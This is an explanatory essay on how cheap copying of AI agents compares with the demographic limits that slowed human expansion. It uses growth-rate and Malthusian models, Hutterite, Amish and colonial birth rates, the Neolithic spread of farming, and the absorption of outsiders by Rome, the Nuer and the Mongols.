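# Cheap copying of AI agents and the demographic limits on historical expansion

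## What does it mean for a people or a family of AI agents to multiply?

For most of history, a people or a state could grow only by having children, receiving migrants, or assimilating outsiders through conquest, marriage, citizenship or conversion. A child needs fifteen or twenty years before it can do an adult's work or raise children of its own, and newcomers need time to adopt the group's ways. This limited how fast any group could spread, however much its rulers wanted it to.

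AI agents, programs that use a trained model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, multiply by copying. Once a company has trained a model, it can start another copy in minutes, with all the skills of the original. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about software copies of human brains, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that such copies need no upbringing or schooling, so their number could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and somebody could pay for it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that population changes that take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

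An old worry about competition is that groups that put everything into growth may crowd out groups that don't. Among humans this has usually been slow, but cheap copying of AI agents might make it fast. Working out whether it would takes a few ideas from population biology and economics, two of which are very easy to mix up.

### Lineages and members

A lineage is a line of people, states or AI agents that passes on its way of behaving to its successors or copies. *Populations without Reproduction* (2022) separates the two parts of this definition, multiplication and inheritance. An empire that conquers a province without winning over its inhabitants has multiplied its subjects but passed on very little of its way of behaving.

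An expansionist lineage puts most of its surplus, meaning whatever remains after sustaining its existing members, into growing its numbers, territory or resources. A restrained lineage spends much of its surplus on other things, or leaves available room for growth unused. Both labels describe conduct, so a farming people that clears forest for every new household is expansionist even if nobody in it has ever thought about expansion.

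Human parents pass on their values rather unreliably, and the children of zealots often turn out moderate. Hanson expected copying to transmit values much more faithfully. That seems right for the copied file, which is identical to the original, but less clearly right for behaviour. The same model can act very differently depending on the instructions and text it is given, so two identical copies with different instructions might not belong to the same lineage in any useful sense.

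The members of a people are persons, the members of a state are subjects, and for AI the members are running copies of a model. A "running copy" needs defining. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of three things, if any, has a mind: the model itself, the piece of hardware that runs it, or the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation. Whatever the answer, the virtual instance is the sensible unit for a head count, because a single chip can handle many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between chips. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person. Counting copies doesn't require an answer, since each copy does its own work and needs its own share of the hardware.

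Developers already draw family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces how traits pass and mutate among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines such a tree as having an original model at its root and exactly one parent for every other model, which is made by training that parent further on some task. These trees show descent but not population size. Each model occupies one place in the tree, whether it has no members because nobody runs it or a million because it is working on a million tasks.

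### Training a model and running it

A model consists largely of weights, often billions of numbers, which determine its output for any input. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs, using an enormous amount of text and other data. For a leading model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model doesn't change the weights. The chips apply the same numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and store anything particular to one conversation in a separate working memory, the key-value cache. Many conversations can therefore share one set of weights in a chip's memory, and an extra copy requires no extra training.

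Adding another copy of an AI agent requires no new training, but it does require memory. In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran up to 20 agents at once on a single Nvidia H100 chip, all using one model with 30 billion weights. An agent that has built up 50,000 tokens of context fills 4.6 GiB of cache. The chip has about 32 GiB free once the weights are loaded, so only about six such agents fit. The other agents' caches had to go into slower memory or onto disk. However many agents the researchers started, the chip worked on only four to nine requests at a time, and at the busiest moments as many as 14 agents were waiting.

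### Growth rates and shares

A population that grows at a constant yearly rate $r$ multiplies by $e^{rt}$ over $t$ years. Its doubling time is $\ln 2 / r$, or roughly 0.69 divided by the rate. A population doubles in 69 years at 1% a year and in 139 years at 0.5%.

Now put two lineages, A and B, side by side and divide the size of one by the size of the other:

$$\frac{N_A(t)}{N_B(t)} = \frac{N_A(0)}{N_B(0)}\, e^{(r_A - r_B)t}$$

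When the size of one group is divided by the size of the other, any growth they share cancels out. How quickly one gains on the other therefore depends only on the difference between their growth rates.

Suppose lineage A starts with 1% of the population and grows by 1.0% a year, while everyone else grows by 0.5%. To become half the population, A must increase its ratio to everyone else 99-fold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1. With a growth gap of 0.005 a year, this takes ln(99) / 0.005 ≈ 919 years. A's share follows an S-curve, taking 480 years to rise from 1% to 10% and another 439 to reach half. For most of those first 480 years, A would look like a small, stable minority.

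A grows twice as fast as the rest, but the ratio of two growth rates does not determine how fast one type replaces another. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) warns biologists against using that ratio as a summary. If A grew by 2.0% and the rest by 1.5%, A would be growing only a third faster than the rest, but it would still need the same 919 years.

The example is unrealistic, though, because people would run short of land long before the 919 years were over. In that time, the rest of the population multiplies 99-fold and lineage A about 9,800-fold, which makes the total 196 times larger than at the start. A country of five million people would grow to 980 million.

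### The Malthusian model

The standard account of what then happens goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Ashraf and Galor (2011) give a compact modern version in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*.

Start with a fixed amount of land, $X$. Workers, $L$ of them, farm it with technology of level $A$, and their total output is $(AX)^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters. Output per worker is then

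$$y = \left(\frac{AX}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

which falls as $L$ rises. These are diminishing returns: every additional pair of hands has less land to work with.

Parents spend a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of their income $y$ on children, and each surviving child costs $\rho$ to raise, so each adult has $n = \gamma y / \rho$ surviving children. (The model gives every child one parent, so the population exactly replaces itself when $n = 1$.) When income is high, $n$ is above 1 and the population grows, which leaves less land per person and lowers income. Growth stops when $n$ reaches 1, at an income of $y = \rho/\gamma$. Economists usually call this level subsistence, the income that is just enough to support a worker and, in this model, to replace that worker with another. For a software worker, the equivalent is the cost of its hardware and power.

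Technology, $A$, appears in the expression for long-run population, $L = (\gamma/\rho)^{1/\alpha} AX$, but not in the one for subsistence income. If $A$ doubles, people are richer for a while and have more children, until the population has doubled and income per person has fallen back to its original level.

Ashraf and Galor simplify by counting only surviving children. Pfister and Fertig (2020), in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, treat births and deaths separately. Higher wages raise the birth rate and lower the death rate. In their example, a plague epidemic kills many people, and the survivors earn more because labour is scarce. Births then rise, deaths fall, and over the following generations population and wages drift back to where they were.

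The historical evidence broadly fits this description. Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Places with better land, or with an earlier start in farming (their stand-in for technology), had denser populations but no detectably higher incomes. Income figures for those centuries are scarce, which weakens the finding on income, but the estimated effects on income were also about a tenth the size of those on population. England fits the pattern too. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) shows that repeated plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450 while real wages rose substantially, and that by 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels.

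This adjustment was slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes in England added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, whereas in the textbook equations it doubles the number of children. At that rate, a population hit by plague needed more than a century to recover half its losses. Wages could stay well above subsistence for several generations. In eighteenth-century Germany the mechanism hardly worked at all. Pfister and Fertig find that the population kept growing from 1730 to 1799 even though real wages fell steeply. The Malthusian model therefore gives the direction of slow, long-run change, but it isn't a reliable way to predict what people earned in any particular decade.

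The drift has since stopped in rich countries because people began having fewer children as their incomes rose. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky argues that instant copying of adults would restore the old link between output and population. Raising a child takes years of somebody's life, whereas a copy can be bought, so more output would mean more money for copies.

### Two limits

The speed limit is the fastest rate at which a lineage can multiply when resources are plentiful. The capacity limit is the largest number of members that the available land, food, chips or power can support.

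Settlers in an empty valley face the speed limit. They have all the land they could want, but their numbers rise only as fast as women can bear children and keep them alive. A few centuries later, their descendants farm every field and face the capacity limit instead. A better plough would let more of them live in the valley, but it would not shorten pregnancy.

Ashraf and Galor's equations limit how large a population can get but not how fast it can grow. The number of children rises in step with income without any ceiling, so a sufficiently rich parent would have fifty children. This simplification is harmless for people as long as incomes stay low, and it is much closer to the truth for software.

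The two limits also differ in how they affect which lineage displaces another. If two lineages share the same land and wages, but A spends 12% of its income on children and B spends 10%, A will displace B. While A is rare, income stays at the level where B just replaces itself, so A grows by a fifth every generation. Once A dominates, it has pushed income down to the level where A just replaces itself, and at that income B has only 0.83 children per adult and shrinks. Full land doesn't protect B, because crowding lowers both lineages' children per adult in the same proportion and cancels out of the comparison, much as average growth cancels in the equations of *Equilibrium and Competition in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026). Land of its own that A cannot enter would protect B.

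The outcome is different if A only multiplies faster. Chevin describes two types that multiply at different speeds but have the same carrying capacity, the biologists' term for the capacity limit. The faster type gains share while there is room. As the population fills up, both growth rates fall towards zero, so the gap between them closes and the shares stay roughly where they are. Growing faster in an empty valley can give a lineage a much larger share, but speed alone does not let it displace neighbours who were there when the valley filled.

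Copying may remove the limit that slow reproduction puts on population growth, but leave the limit set by available resources. Shulman and Bostrom write that software can be copied quickly "provided computer hardware is available", and that the number of copies can grow explosively until other constraints bind. They add that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as its output covers the cost. The resource limit can therefore rise, but only as fast as factories and power stations allow. Once a lineage of agents has filled every chip its owners can get, it grows only as fast as they get more chips. The growth formula should use that rate, even if a copy takes only minutes to start.

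Even a very high growth rate doesn't by itself make a takeover fast, because restrained lineages can copy their agents too. If copying adds the same amount to every lineage's growth rate, the gap stays at half a percentage point and the takeover in the example still takes 919 years. If copying multiplies every rate by a hundred, the gap also grows a hundredfold and the takeover takes about nine years.

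## How fast can a population grow by births alone?

The fastest well-documented growth by births comes from small farming churches in North America whose members have large families and seldom leave. The classic case is the Hutterites, who are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise adults rather than infants. They own property in common and live in colonies of roughly a hundred people on the northern plains. In the 1870s, 443 immigrants from Russia settled in such colonies in what is now South Dakota. By 1990 there were 31,521 Hutterites, 71 times as many, and very few outsiders had joined. The population had grown by an average of 3.7% a year for more than a century.

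Demographers have unusually good data on the Hutterites because the colonies kept detailed family records, which their preachers checked. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* draws on complete birth histories for 562 families. Married Hutterite women of the generations up to the early 1900s had about ten children each.

Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer published the best-known study of the Hutterites in 1953, and Laing's *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (1980) uses it as a baseline. In 1950 the Hutterites had 45.9 births per thousand people, and births exceeded deaths by 41.5 per thousand. The population was therefore growing by 4.15% a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years. The US birth rate at the time was 24.1 per thousand, according to Time magazine.

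The two Hutterite figures differ by the death rate, which was only 4.4 per thousand. It was so low partly because most Hutterites were young and partly because they had modern medicine. Few earlier peoples could have combined families of ten children with so few deaths, so 4% a year is a generous estimate of how fast a human population can grow by births alone.

Old Colony Mennonites, an Anabaptist group like the Hutterites, also had large families. Felt, Ridley and colleagues (1990), in *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico*, examined the birth histories of 560 women. Those over 45 had a median of 9.5 live births, compared with 10.4 among the Hutterites, and the intervals between births were similar in both groups.

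### Colonial America and the Amish

Colonial British America grew more slowly than the Hutterites, but with eighteenth-century medicine and a far larger population. In *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, People of Countries, Etc* (1751), Benjamin Franklin put the English population of North America at over a million, descended from barely 80,000 migrants. He supposed that it would double every 25 years, which is 2.8% a year. In another piece, printed in *Essays of Benjamin Franklin*, he wrote that the northern colonies doubled in about that time without counting newcomers, and cited Rhode Island, which received the fewest, as an example. In 1798, Thomas Malthus adopted 25 years as his standard doubling time for an unchecked population.

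Franklin's numbers don't fit together perfectly. Growing from 80,000 people to a million takes 3.6 doublings, or 91 years at his rate. That would work if nearly all the migrants had landed by 1660, but they kept arriving throughout the following century. Either the colonists multiplied even faster than Franklin thought, or more than 80,000 people had immigrated. *Causes and consequences of population growth*, a study of Franklin's essay, finds it very likely that he underestimated immigration. Births alone therefore probably took a little longer than 25 years to double the population of the colonies as a whole.

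The Amish, another Anabaptist people, are growing at a similar speed today. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that their North American population has grown from about 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200, and that it doubles about every 20 years. Those two population figures imply growth of 3.1% a year and a doubling time nearer 22 years. *How Do I Count Thee?* calculates doubling times for Amish households, settlements, church districts and ordained men, and most are also within a few years of 20. The latest yearly increase, about 10,245 people, was only 2.5%. This might be the start of a slowdown, but a single year's change is weak evidence because the estimates rest on almanacs, newsletters and local informants.

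Amish families are smaller than Hutterite families once were. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, compared a national survey with records from 71 Amish directories and found just over six children per woman in both. They also found modest evidence that some married couples limit their families, though not among the strictest groups.

| Population | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
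|---|---|---|
| Hutterites, 1950 | 4.15% | 17 years |
| Amish, 2017–2026 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Colonial British America, Franklin's estimate | 2.8% | 25 years |

### What sets the ceiling

Two quantities largely determine how fast a population can grow by births. One is $R$, the number of daughters per woman who survive and have children themselves. The other is $T$, the length of a generation, which is the average age of mothers when they give birth. The population multiplies by $R$ in each generation, so its yearly growth rate is approximately

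$$r \approx \frac{\ln R}{T}$$

Suppose women have ten children each, nine grow up to have families, and a generation lasts 30 years. Half the survivors are daughters, so $R$ is 4.5 and the population grows by 5% a year. That is somewhat above the Hutterite rate, partly because some Hutterite women never married. If only five of the ten children survive, growth falls to 3.1%. With five children per woman, half of whom survive, growth falls to 0.7%, and the population takes 93 years to double.

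Having more children raises the growth rate only slowly, because the rate depends on the logarithm of $R$. If every woman had twenty children and eighteen survived, the population would grow by 7.3% a year and still need more than nine years to double. Shortening the generation would help much more, since halving $T$ doubles the growth rate. But $T$ can only fall so far, because women cannot have children before puberty.

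Franklin made a similar calculation in *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, etc*. He assumed that each American marriage produced eight births and that half the children grew up, so each couple left four adults. He also assumed marriage at about 20, and concluded that the population must double at least every 20 years. But a couple who marry at 20 have their eight children over the next two decades, and the average birth comes when the mother is about 30, so the population would double in about 30 years. For his forecast, he sensibly used a slower doubling time of 25 years.

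Age at marriage mattered in colonial America because it usually determined when a woman had her first child. Franklin argued that people marry earlier where they can easily support a family, and that cheap land made this possible. Early marriage raises the growth rate by giving women more years to have children and by shortening the time between generations. Hutterite women in 1950 married at 22 on average, so even their birth rate was below the biological maximum.

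The time between births also limits growth. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* puts a woman's chance of conceiving at roughly 20–30% per menstrual cycle, so conception takes three to five months on average, and pregnancy takes another nine. Breastfeeding then suppresses ovulation, often for a long time. Among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa, births come about four years apart, so a woman has only about five in twenty years. Hutterite women were largely free of this restraint. In most societies before modern birth control, women had four to six children, and at least half of those children died before they could have any of their own, so four births per woman would barely have replaced the parents.

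A group that grows by births also loses members when children grow up and leave. Elizabethtown College estimates that about 85% or more of Amish children join the church as adults. Losing 15% of each generation lowers growth by about half a percentage point a year. Hutterite colonies kept 98% of their children into the 1970s, according to research cited in Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*.

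### The years it takes to raise an adult

A state needs adults to serve as soldiers and a village needs adults to plough, but births add only children. A ruler who persuades every couple to have another child this year will get no extra recruits for 15 to 20 years, and in the meantime the parents have another child to feed.

The burden of raising children rises with the growth rate. When a population doubles in 17 years by births alone, at least half its members are under 17, because everyone older was alive when the population was half its present size, and some of those people have since died. The Hutterites were in this position in 1950, and each adult had, on average, at least one child or teenager to support. Fast growth by births therefore takes up much of the labour that a people could have used for clearing land, fighting or trade.

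High child mortality makes each adult more expensive still. If half of all children die, parents have to bear two for every one who grows up, and the food and care they gave the other bring no adult in return. (The loss is smaller than a whole upbringing, since most of these deaths come early.)

### How births limit the spread over land

Slow births also limit how fast a people can occupy territory. The archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Cavalli-Sforza studied this in the first farmers of Europe, whose way of life came from the Near East during the Neolithic, the period when farming replaced foraging. Their 1971 study, described in *Go West, Early Man* (2005), used radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites. They proposed that farming spread in a "wave of advance", in which farming families grew, some of the children settled a little farther out, and their own children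 did the same.

Let $N$ be the number of people per square kilometre at a distance $x$ from the starting point. The model is

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 N}{\partial x^2} + rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

The last term describes growth by births, which occurs at rate $r$ when land is plentiful and slows as $N$ approaches the capacity limit $K$. The term with $D$ describes movement, where $D$ is the average squared distance between a parent's home and a grown child's home, divided by four times the length of a generation. If $D$ is 15 square kilometres a year and a generation lasts 25 years, a typical move is about 39 kilometres per generation.

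At the outermost edge there are very few people, so $N/K$ is almost zero and crowding drops out. Suppose the density there falls off with distance as $e^{-k(x-vt)}$, where $v$ is the speed of the front and $k$ measures how steeply the settlement thins out. Putting this into the equation gives $v = Dk + r/k$. The smallest value this can take is

$$v = 2\sqrt{rD}$$

and a population that starts from a limited area and spreads into empty land settles down to this speed. With $r$ at 0.03 a year, close to the growth of colonial America, and $D$ at 15, the front moves 1.3 kilometres a year.

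The speed of the front does not depend on $K$, the number of people each square kilometre can support. Better farming that raises $K$ fills the land behind the front more densely, but it speeds up the front only if it also makes families grow faster or move farther. Because the speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, a population would have to grow four times as fast to double the front's speed by births alone.

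Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza's sites gave an average of about 1 kilometre a year, a little slower than the formula. One reason may be that the basic model lets people move continuously from birth, whereas real children stay with their parents until they are grown. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* tests a corrected version that includes this delay:

$$v = \frac{2\sqrt{rD}}{1 + rT/2}$$

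With generations of 25 years, the speed of spread in the example falls from 1.3 to 0.98 kilometres a year. This agrees well with the archaeological dates, which give a range of 0.6–1.3 and show no overall tendency for the spread to speed up or slow down.

Many other growth rates would also fit well, though. If the farming population had grown by only 1% a year, the corrected formula would give 0.69 kilometres, and at the Hutterites' 4% it would give 1.03, both within the archaeological range. The match supports the general picture of slow spread by growing families, but it doesn't show how large those families were.

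It also doesn't show that the farmers did all the spreading, since foragers could have taken up farming from their neighbours. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* uses a model with both processes and attributes about 60% of the European speed to population movement and 40% to adoption. In southern Africa, where adoption mattered more, the Neolithic way of life spread at 1.4–3.3 kilometres a year. People already living on the land could also slow the farmers down. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* adds competition for space to the delayed model to account for this.

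Even the faster of these speeds is very slow compared with conquest. At 1 kilometre a year, farmers would take 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres.

### Which families gain from a moving frontier

Families at a frontier have more land available than those behind it, a difference the wave-of-advance model leaves out. In *Deep Human Genealogies Reveal a Selective Advantage to Be on an Expanding Wave Front*, Claudia Moreau and colleagues (2011) studied how this difference affected descent in Quebec. They used genealogies covering more than a million people to reconstruct how settlement spread through the Charlevoix and Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean regions between 1686 and 1960, which let them compare women at the edge of settlement with women in the longer-settled core.

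Women at the front had about 20% higher effective fertility, which counts only children who went on to marry, so their families made up a growing share of the later population. Most people in Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean today descend from ancestors who lived on or near the front, and those ancestors contributed more to today's gene pool than people in the core did.

In this case, expansion changed who descended from whom within a few centuries. Even a permanent 20% advantage, though, would need about 25 generations, or 750 years, to take a lineage from 1% of the population to half. The advantage in Quebec was temporary, because once the frontier moved on, a family had to move with it or live like everybody else in the core.

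Moreau and colleagues also found that effective fertility ran in families at the front but not in the core. They took this to mean that the tendency to have many children could evolve during an expansion. If so, growth would have favoured the lineages most inclined to grow. But the pattern need not be genetic, because parents at a frontier could also pass on land, skills or a preference for marrying young.

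### Why fast growth seldom lasts

Hutterite growth has slowed a great deal since 1950. Laing found that by 1971 natural increase had fallen to about 35.5 per thousand in Alberta, while women's average age at marriage had risen from 22.0 to 24.9 and the share of women over 30 who had never married had risen from 5.4% to 14.8%. By 1990 women averaged 4.8 births. A directory listed 58,392 Hutterites in 2024. Their population has grown by only about 1.8% a year since 1990, a rate that doubles it in 38 years instead of 17.

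Steven Nolt, whose research centre counted the Hutterites in 2024, suggested to Anabaptist World that housing might be part of the reason for this slowdown. Colonies follow a fairly standard building plan, so a couple can't just add a room. When a colony nears 150 members, it has to buy land and put up buildings for a second one, and about half the members move there. Hunger played no part in the slowdown. An expansionist lineage can thus slow down long before it reaches the limit of its food supply, because its members marry later or find expansion expensive.

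Most peoples have never grown like this for long. At 1% a year, a population multiplies more than twenty-thousandfold in a thousand years, yet foraging peoples studied in recent times have typically grown faster than 1%. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* gives a rate of 1.38% a year for the Hadza of Tanzania and an unusually low 0.17% for the !Kung. It also describes a proposal by Gurven and Davison that humans evolved as a colonising species, which grew quickly, sent out migrants and suffered frequent crashes. This would reconcile fast recent growth with very slow growth over millennia, though the crashes are inferred from arithmetic more than observed.

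The long-run average growth rate must have been tiny. If a single couple had made up all of humanity 10,000 years ago, their descendants would have needed to grow by only 0.22% a year to reach today's eight billion. The real average before industry was much lower. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses estimates of world population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE, which implies growth of less than 0.04% a year and a doubling time of about 1,850 years. Even if the population had increased by a factor four times larger over that period, the average would rise to only about 0.05% a year.

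For most of history, something other than the speed of childbearing kept populations small. Malthusians think it was the capacity limit, and Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries supports this.

Ashraf and Galor found a link between early farming and dense population, but crowding might have pushed people into farming in the first place. To get around this, they looked at how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication each region had in prehistory. Regions with more of these species tended to take up farming earlier, and medieval population density could not have affected how many there were. Places where farming began early for this reason still had denser populations many centuries later, so better technology seems to have been a cause of the density.

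In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*, Timothy Guinnane (2023) criticizes the old population figures their test depends on. Ashraf and Galor, like Kremer and many other economists, relied on an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane argues that many of its numbers are little more than guesses. Worse, McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from what they believed about its economy. If they gave a country more people because it had productive farming, a later finding that productive farming led to more people partly repeats their assumption.

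This is a serious problem for the worldwide comparison, and better statistical methods can't fix it. It weakens Bouscasse and colleagues' evidence on England's recovery from the plagues less. At colonial American growth rates, the English could have replaced their losses within a generation or two, but they took about two centuries.

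## How did expanding states grow faster than their birth rates?

States seldom waited for births. They took over people who already existed, which gave them adults who could farm, pay taxes or fight almost at once, after somebody else had borne the cost of raising them. Suppose a state's members grow by births at a yearly rate $r$, and each year it also absorbs outsiders equal to a fraction $a$ of its present population. It then grows at

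$$r + a$$

Judging by the Hutterites, $r$ cannot go much above 4% a year. Human biology does not limit $a$, and a kingdom that conquers a neighbour of its own size doubles its population in a single campaign. Slow births therefore held back farming families on thinly settled land much more than they did states. But absorbed newcomers bring their own way of life, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with births.

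### Rome and its allies

By the 260s BC, Rome had made allies of almost every state in peninsular Italy, some by conquest and others by threats or offers of protection. The allies kept their local governments but gave up control of foreign policy and had to send troops when Rome asked. In *Ab urbe condita*, the Roman historian Livy imagines Alexander the Great invading Italy in the fourth century BC with at most 34,000 men. He lists the peoples who would by then have been Rome's allies or too weak to resist it, from the Sabines and Campanians to the Greek cities of the western coast.

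According to the Greek historian Polybius, as reported by Historia Scripta, Rome could call on 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry in 225 BC, when the Gauls were about to invade. Only 250,000 of the infantry and 23,000 of the cavalry were Romans, about 35% of the total. The rest were allies, who nearly tripled the number of men available. Births alone would have taken just over a century to produce the same increase, even if Rome's population had grown by 1% a year, which was fast for the ancient world.

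Polybius listed men fit to serve, and historians disagree about whether he counted some of them twice. Far fewer fought at any one time. An old history of Rome reproduced by Ellopos estimates that at one point in the war against Hannibal, which began in 218 BC, Rome had at least 200,000 men under arms, about half of them citizens.

Most allies remained without Roman citizenship for more than a century after that. In 91 BC many of them rebelled in the Social War (from *socii*, the Latin for allies), and Rome ended the revolt largely by offering them citizenship. The census recorded about 394,000 citizens in 115 BC and about 910,000 in 70 BC. Most of this increase came from changes in the law, although births alone could have produced the same growth, 1.9% a year, in a healthier population. The new citizens' families had already fought for Rome for generations, so the change raised their status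 more than it added to Rome's strength.

In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire, tens of millions of people. This was the largest increase ever in the number of Roman citizens, but it added no territory because Rome had reached its greatest extent about a century earlier. The emperor gained few new taxpayers, since he could already tax nearly all of them.

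### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer are cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. They had no kings or standing armies, yet they quadrupled their territory between roughly 1820 and 1890, according to Kelly's *Nuer Conquest*. That is an average growth of 2% a year. They took most of the new land from the Dinka, who also herd cattle.

Kelly traced the Nuer advantage partly to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Nuer bridewealth customs led them to maintain larger tribal systems than the Dinka did, so the Nuer could bring more men when a dispute came to a fight (summarised in Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003). If this is right, a marriage custom that nobody had designed for war helped to drive one of the fastest recorded expansions by a people without a state.

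Many Dinka lineages survived their defeat and joined Nuer tribes. Johnson's *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* finds that the Nuer fought the Dinka while conquering the land, and afterwards took individual Dinka into their social and political system. It argues that descriptions of constant hostility between the two peoples are therefore wrong. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Nuer in the 1930s, thought that people of Dinka descent probably made up at least half of most Nuer tribes. In that case, absorption had about doubled the tribes' size. This is a rough estimate, since nobody took a census of either people in 1820.

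### The Mongol empire

When Genghis Khan united the tribes of Mongolia in 1206, he probably ruled fewer than a million people. The *Secret History of the Mongols*, a 13th-century chronicle, lists 95 units in his army, each nominally of a thousand men. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) puts the empire's area at 4 million square kilometres in 1206, 13.5 million when Genghis died in 1227, and 24 million in 1309. Between 1206 and 1227 its territory grew by 5.8% a year, faster than the Hutterite population grew.

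The Mongols absorbed other nomads first. Men from the Turkic-speaking tribes of the steppe already knew how to ride, shoot and live off their herds on a long march, so they needed little retraining. Genghis broke up many defeated tribes and scattered their men among his own units, which made it harder for them to rebel together. For sieges, the Mongols used engineers from China and Iran. By the time they finished conquering China in 1279, they ruled many tens of millions of people, perhaps one in a hundred of them Mongol.

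Measuring by area exaggerates this achievement somewhat because, as Taagepera points out, much of the land the Mongols conquered was steppe, where few people lived. Even so, no plausible birth rate could have produced enough Mongols to hold China and Iran as well.

### Growth by conversion

A religion can also absorb people without conquering them. The best-known estimate of how fast early Christianity grew comes from the sociologist Rodney Stark's *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). Stark started with 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and assumed growth of 40% a decade, or 3.4% a year, which gives a little over six million in AD 300, about a tenth of the Roman Empire's population. At that rate the number of Christians would have doubled every 21 years, about as fast as the Amish population does today. Perhaps half of all children died in childhood at the time, so most of the growth must have come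 from converts.

Stark thought that converts usually joined because friends or relatives already belonged. Each new member brings new acquaintances within reach, so the number of converts rises with the number of members, much as births do. Conversion slows once most of a member's friends have already joined.

Critics object that Stark did not measure the 40%. He chose it because it connects a guessed number of Christians in AD 40 to a guessed number in AD 300. The guesses matter less than they might seem to, since growth from 10,000 to three million would still be 2.2% a year. A constant rate is harder to defend. The historian Bart Ehrman argues that Christianity grew much faster in its first decades and more slowly afterwards. This seems likely, because a few successful preachers can double a movement of a few hundred people in a year.

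A convert joins a group by accepting at least some of its beliefs and habits, which a conquered subject need not do, so the number of converts is a closer measure of a lineage's growth than the number of subjects.

### How newcomers change the group

A growing state can lose the way of life that made it grow. Let $s$ be the share of its members who live by the original customs. Newcomers learn from the people around them, so suppose that a fraction $gs$ of them adopt those customs, where $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the state assimilates people. Suppose also that children follow their parents. The state's population still grows at $r + a$, but the number of people who follow the original customs grows only at $r + ga$. Their share therefore shrinks:

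$$s(t) = s(0)\,e^{-(1-g)at}$$

If births add 0.5% a year, absorption adds 3%, and half of newcomers adopt the original customs ($g = 0.5$), the state grows almost sixfold in 50 years. The number of people who follow those customs nearly triples, far more than births alone would have produced, but their share of the population falls to 47%. If newcomers never adopt the customs ($g = 0$), the state grows just as fast and the share falls to 22%.

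The Mongols come closest to this last case. In the west, the Golden Horde gradually adopted the Turkic language of its subjects, and its rulers became Muslims. The Mongol rulers of Iran converted to Islam in 1295, and those in China governed largely through Chinese institutions. The empire broke up around 1310, but later conquerors still wanted a connection with Genghis Khan. Timur, who conquered much of Central Asia and Iran in the late fourteenth century, ruled in the name of Genghis's descendants. Taagepera finds this craving for legitimacy puzzling, since Genghis had no legitimacy beyond military force. The prestige of the ruling family spread much farther than the Mongols' language or nomadic way of life.

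Dilution among the Nuer was milder. Johnson found that some Nuer groups, through marriage and kinship, became closer to their Dinka neighbours than to related Nuer who lived farther away, and Dinka clan spirits entered Nuer religion. Still, the absorbed Dinka became Nuer in language and allegiance, and the Nuer kept expanding as they absorbed them. Absorbing people in small numbers probably helped, because a Dinka who joined a Nuer settlement alone or by marriage had Nuer neighbours to learn from every day, whereas people in a conquered Chinese village could go generations without meeting a Mongol.

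Rome falls between these two. Latin replaced most other languages in Italy and much of the western empire, but the eastern half kept speaking Greek. Provincials came to supply most of the soldiers and eventually the emperors. Rome's system of conquest, in which allies supplied troops and shared the plunder, had largely stopped by the time most of its subjects became Romans, so their customs probably didn't end it.

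One way to avoid dilution is to keep outsiders out, as the Hutterites did, but then growth cannot exceed the birth rate. (Moving chips from one AI model to another resembles absorption without this cost, since the chips bring no customs with them.)

### How long one group's practices take to replace another's

Anthropologists have tried to measure this kind of replacement directly in small societies. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used records of warfare in New Guinea to test cultural group selection, the idea that customs that help a group win conflicts spread because groups without them lose and disappear.

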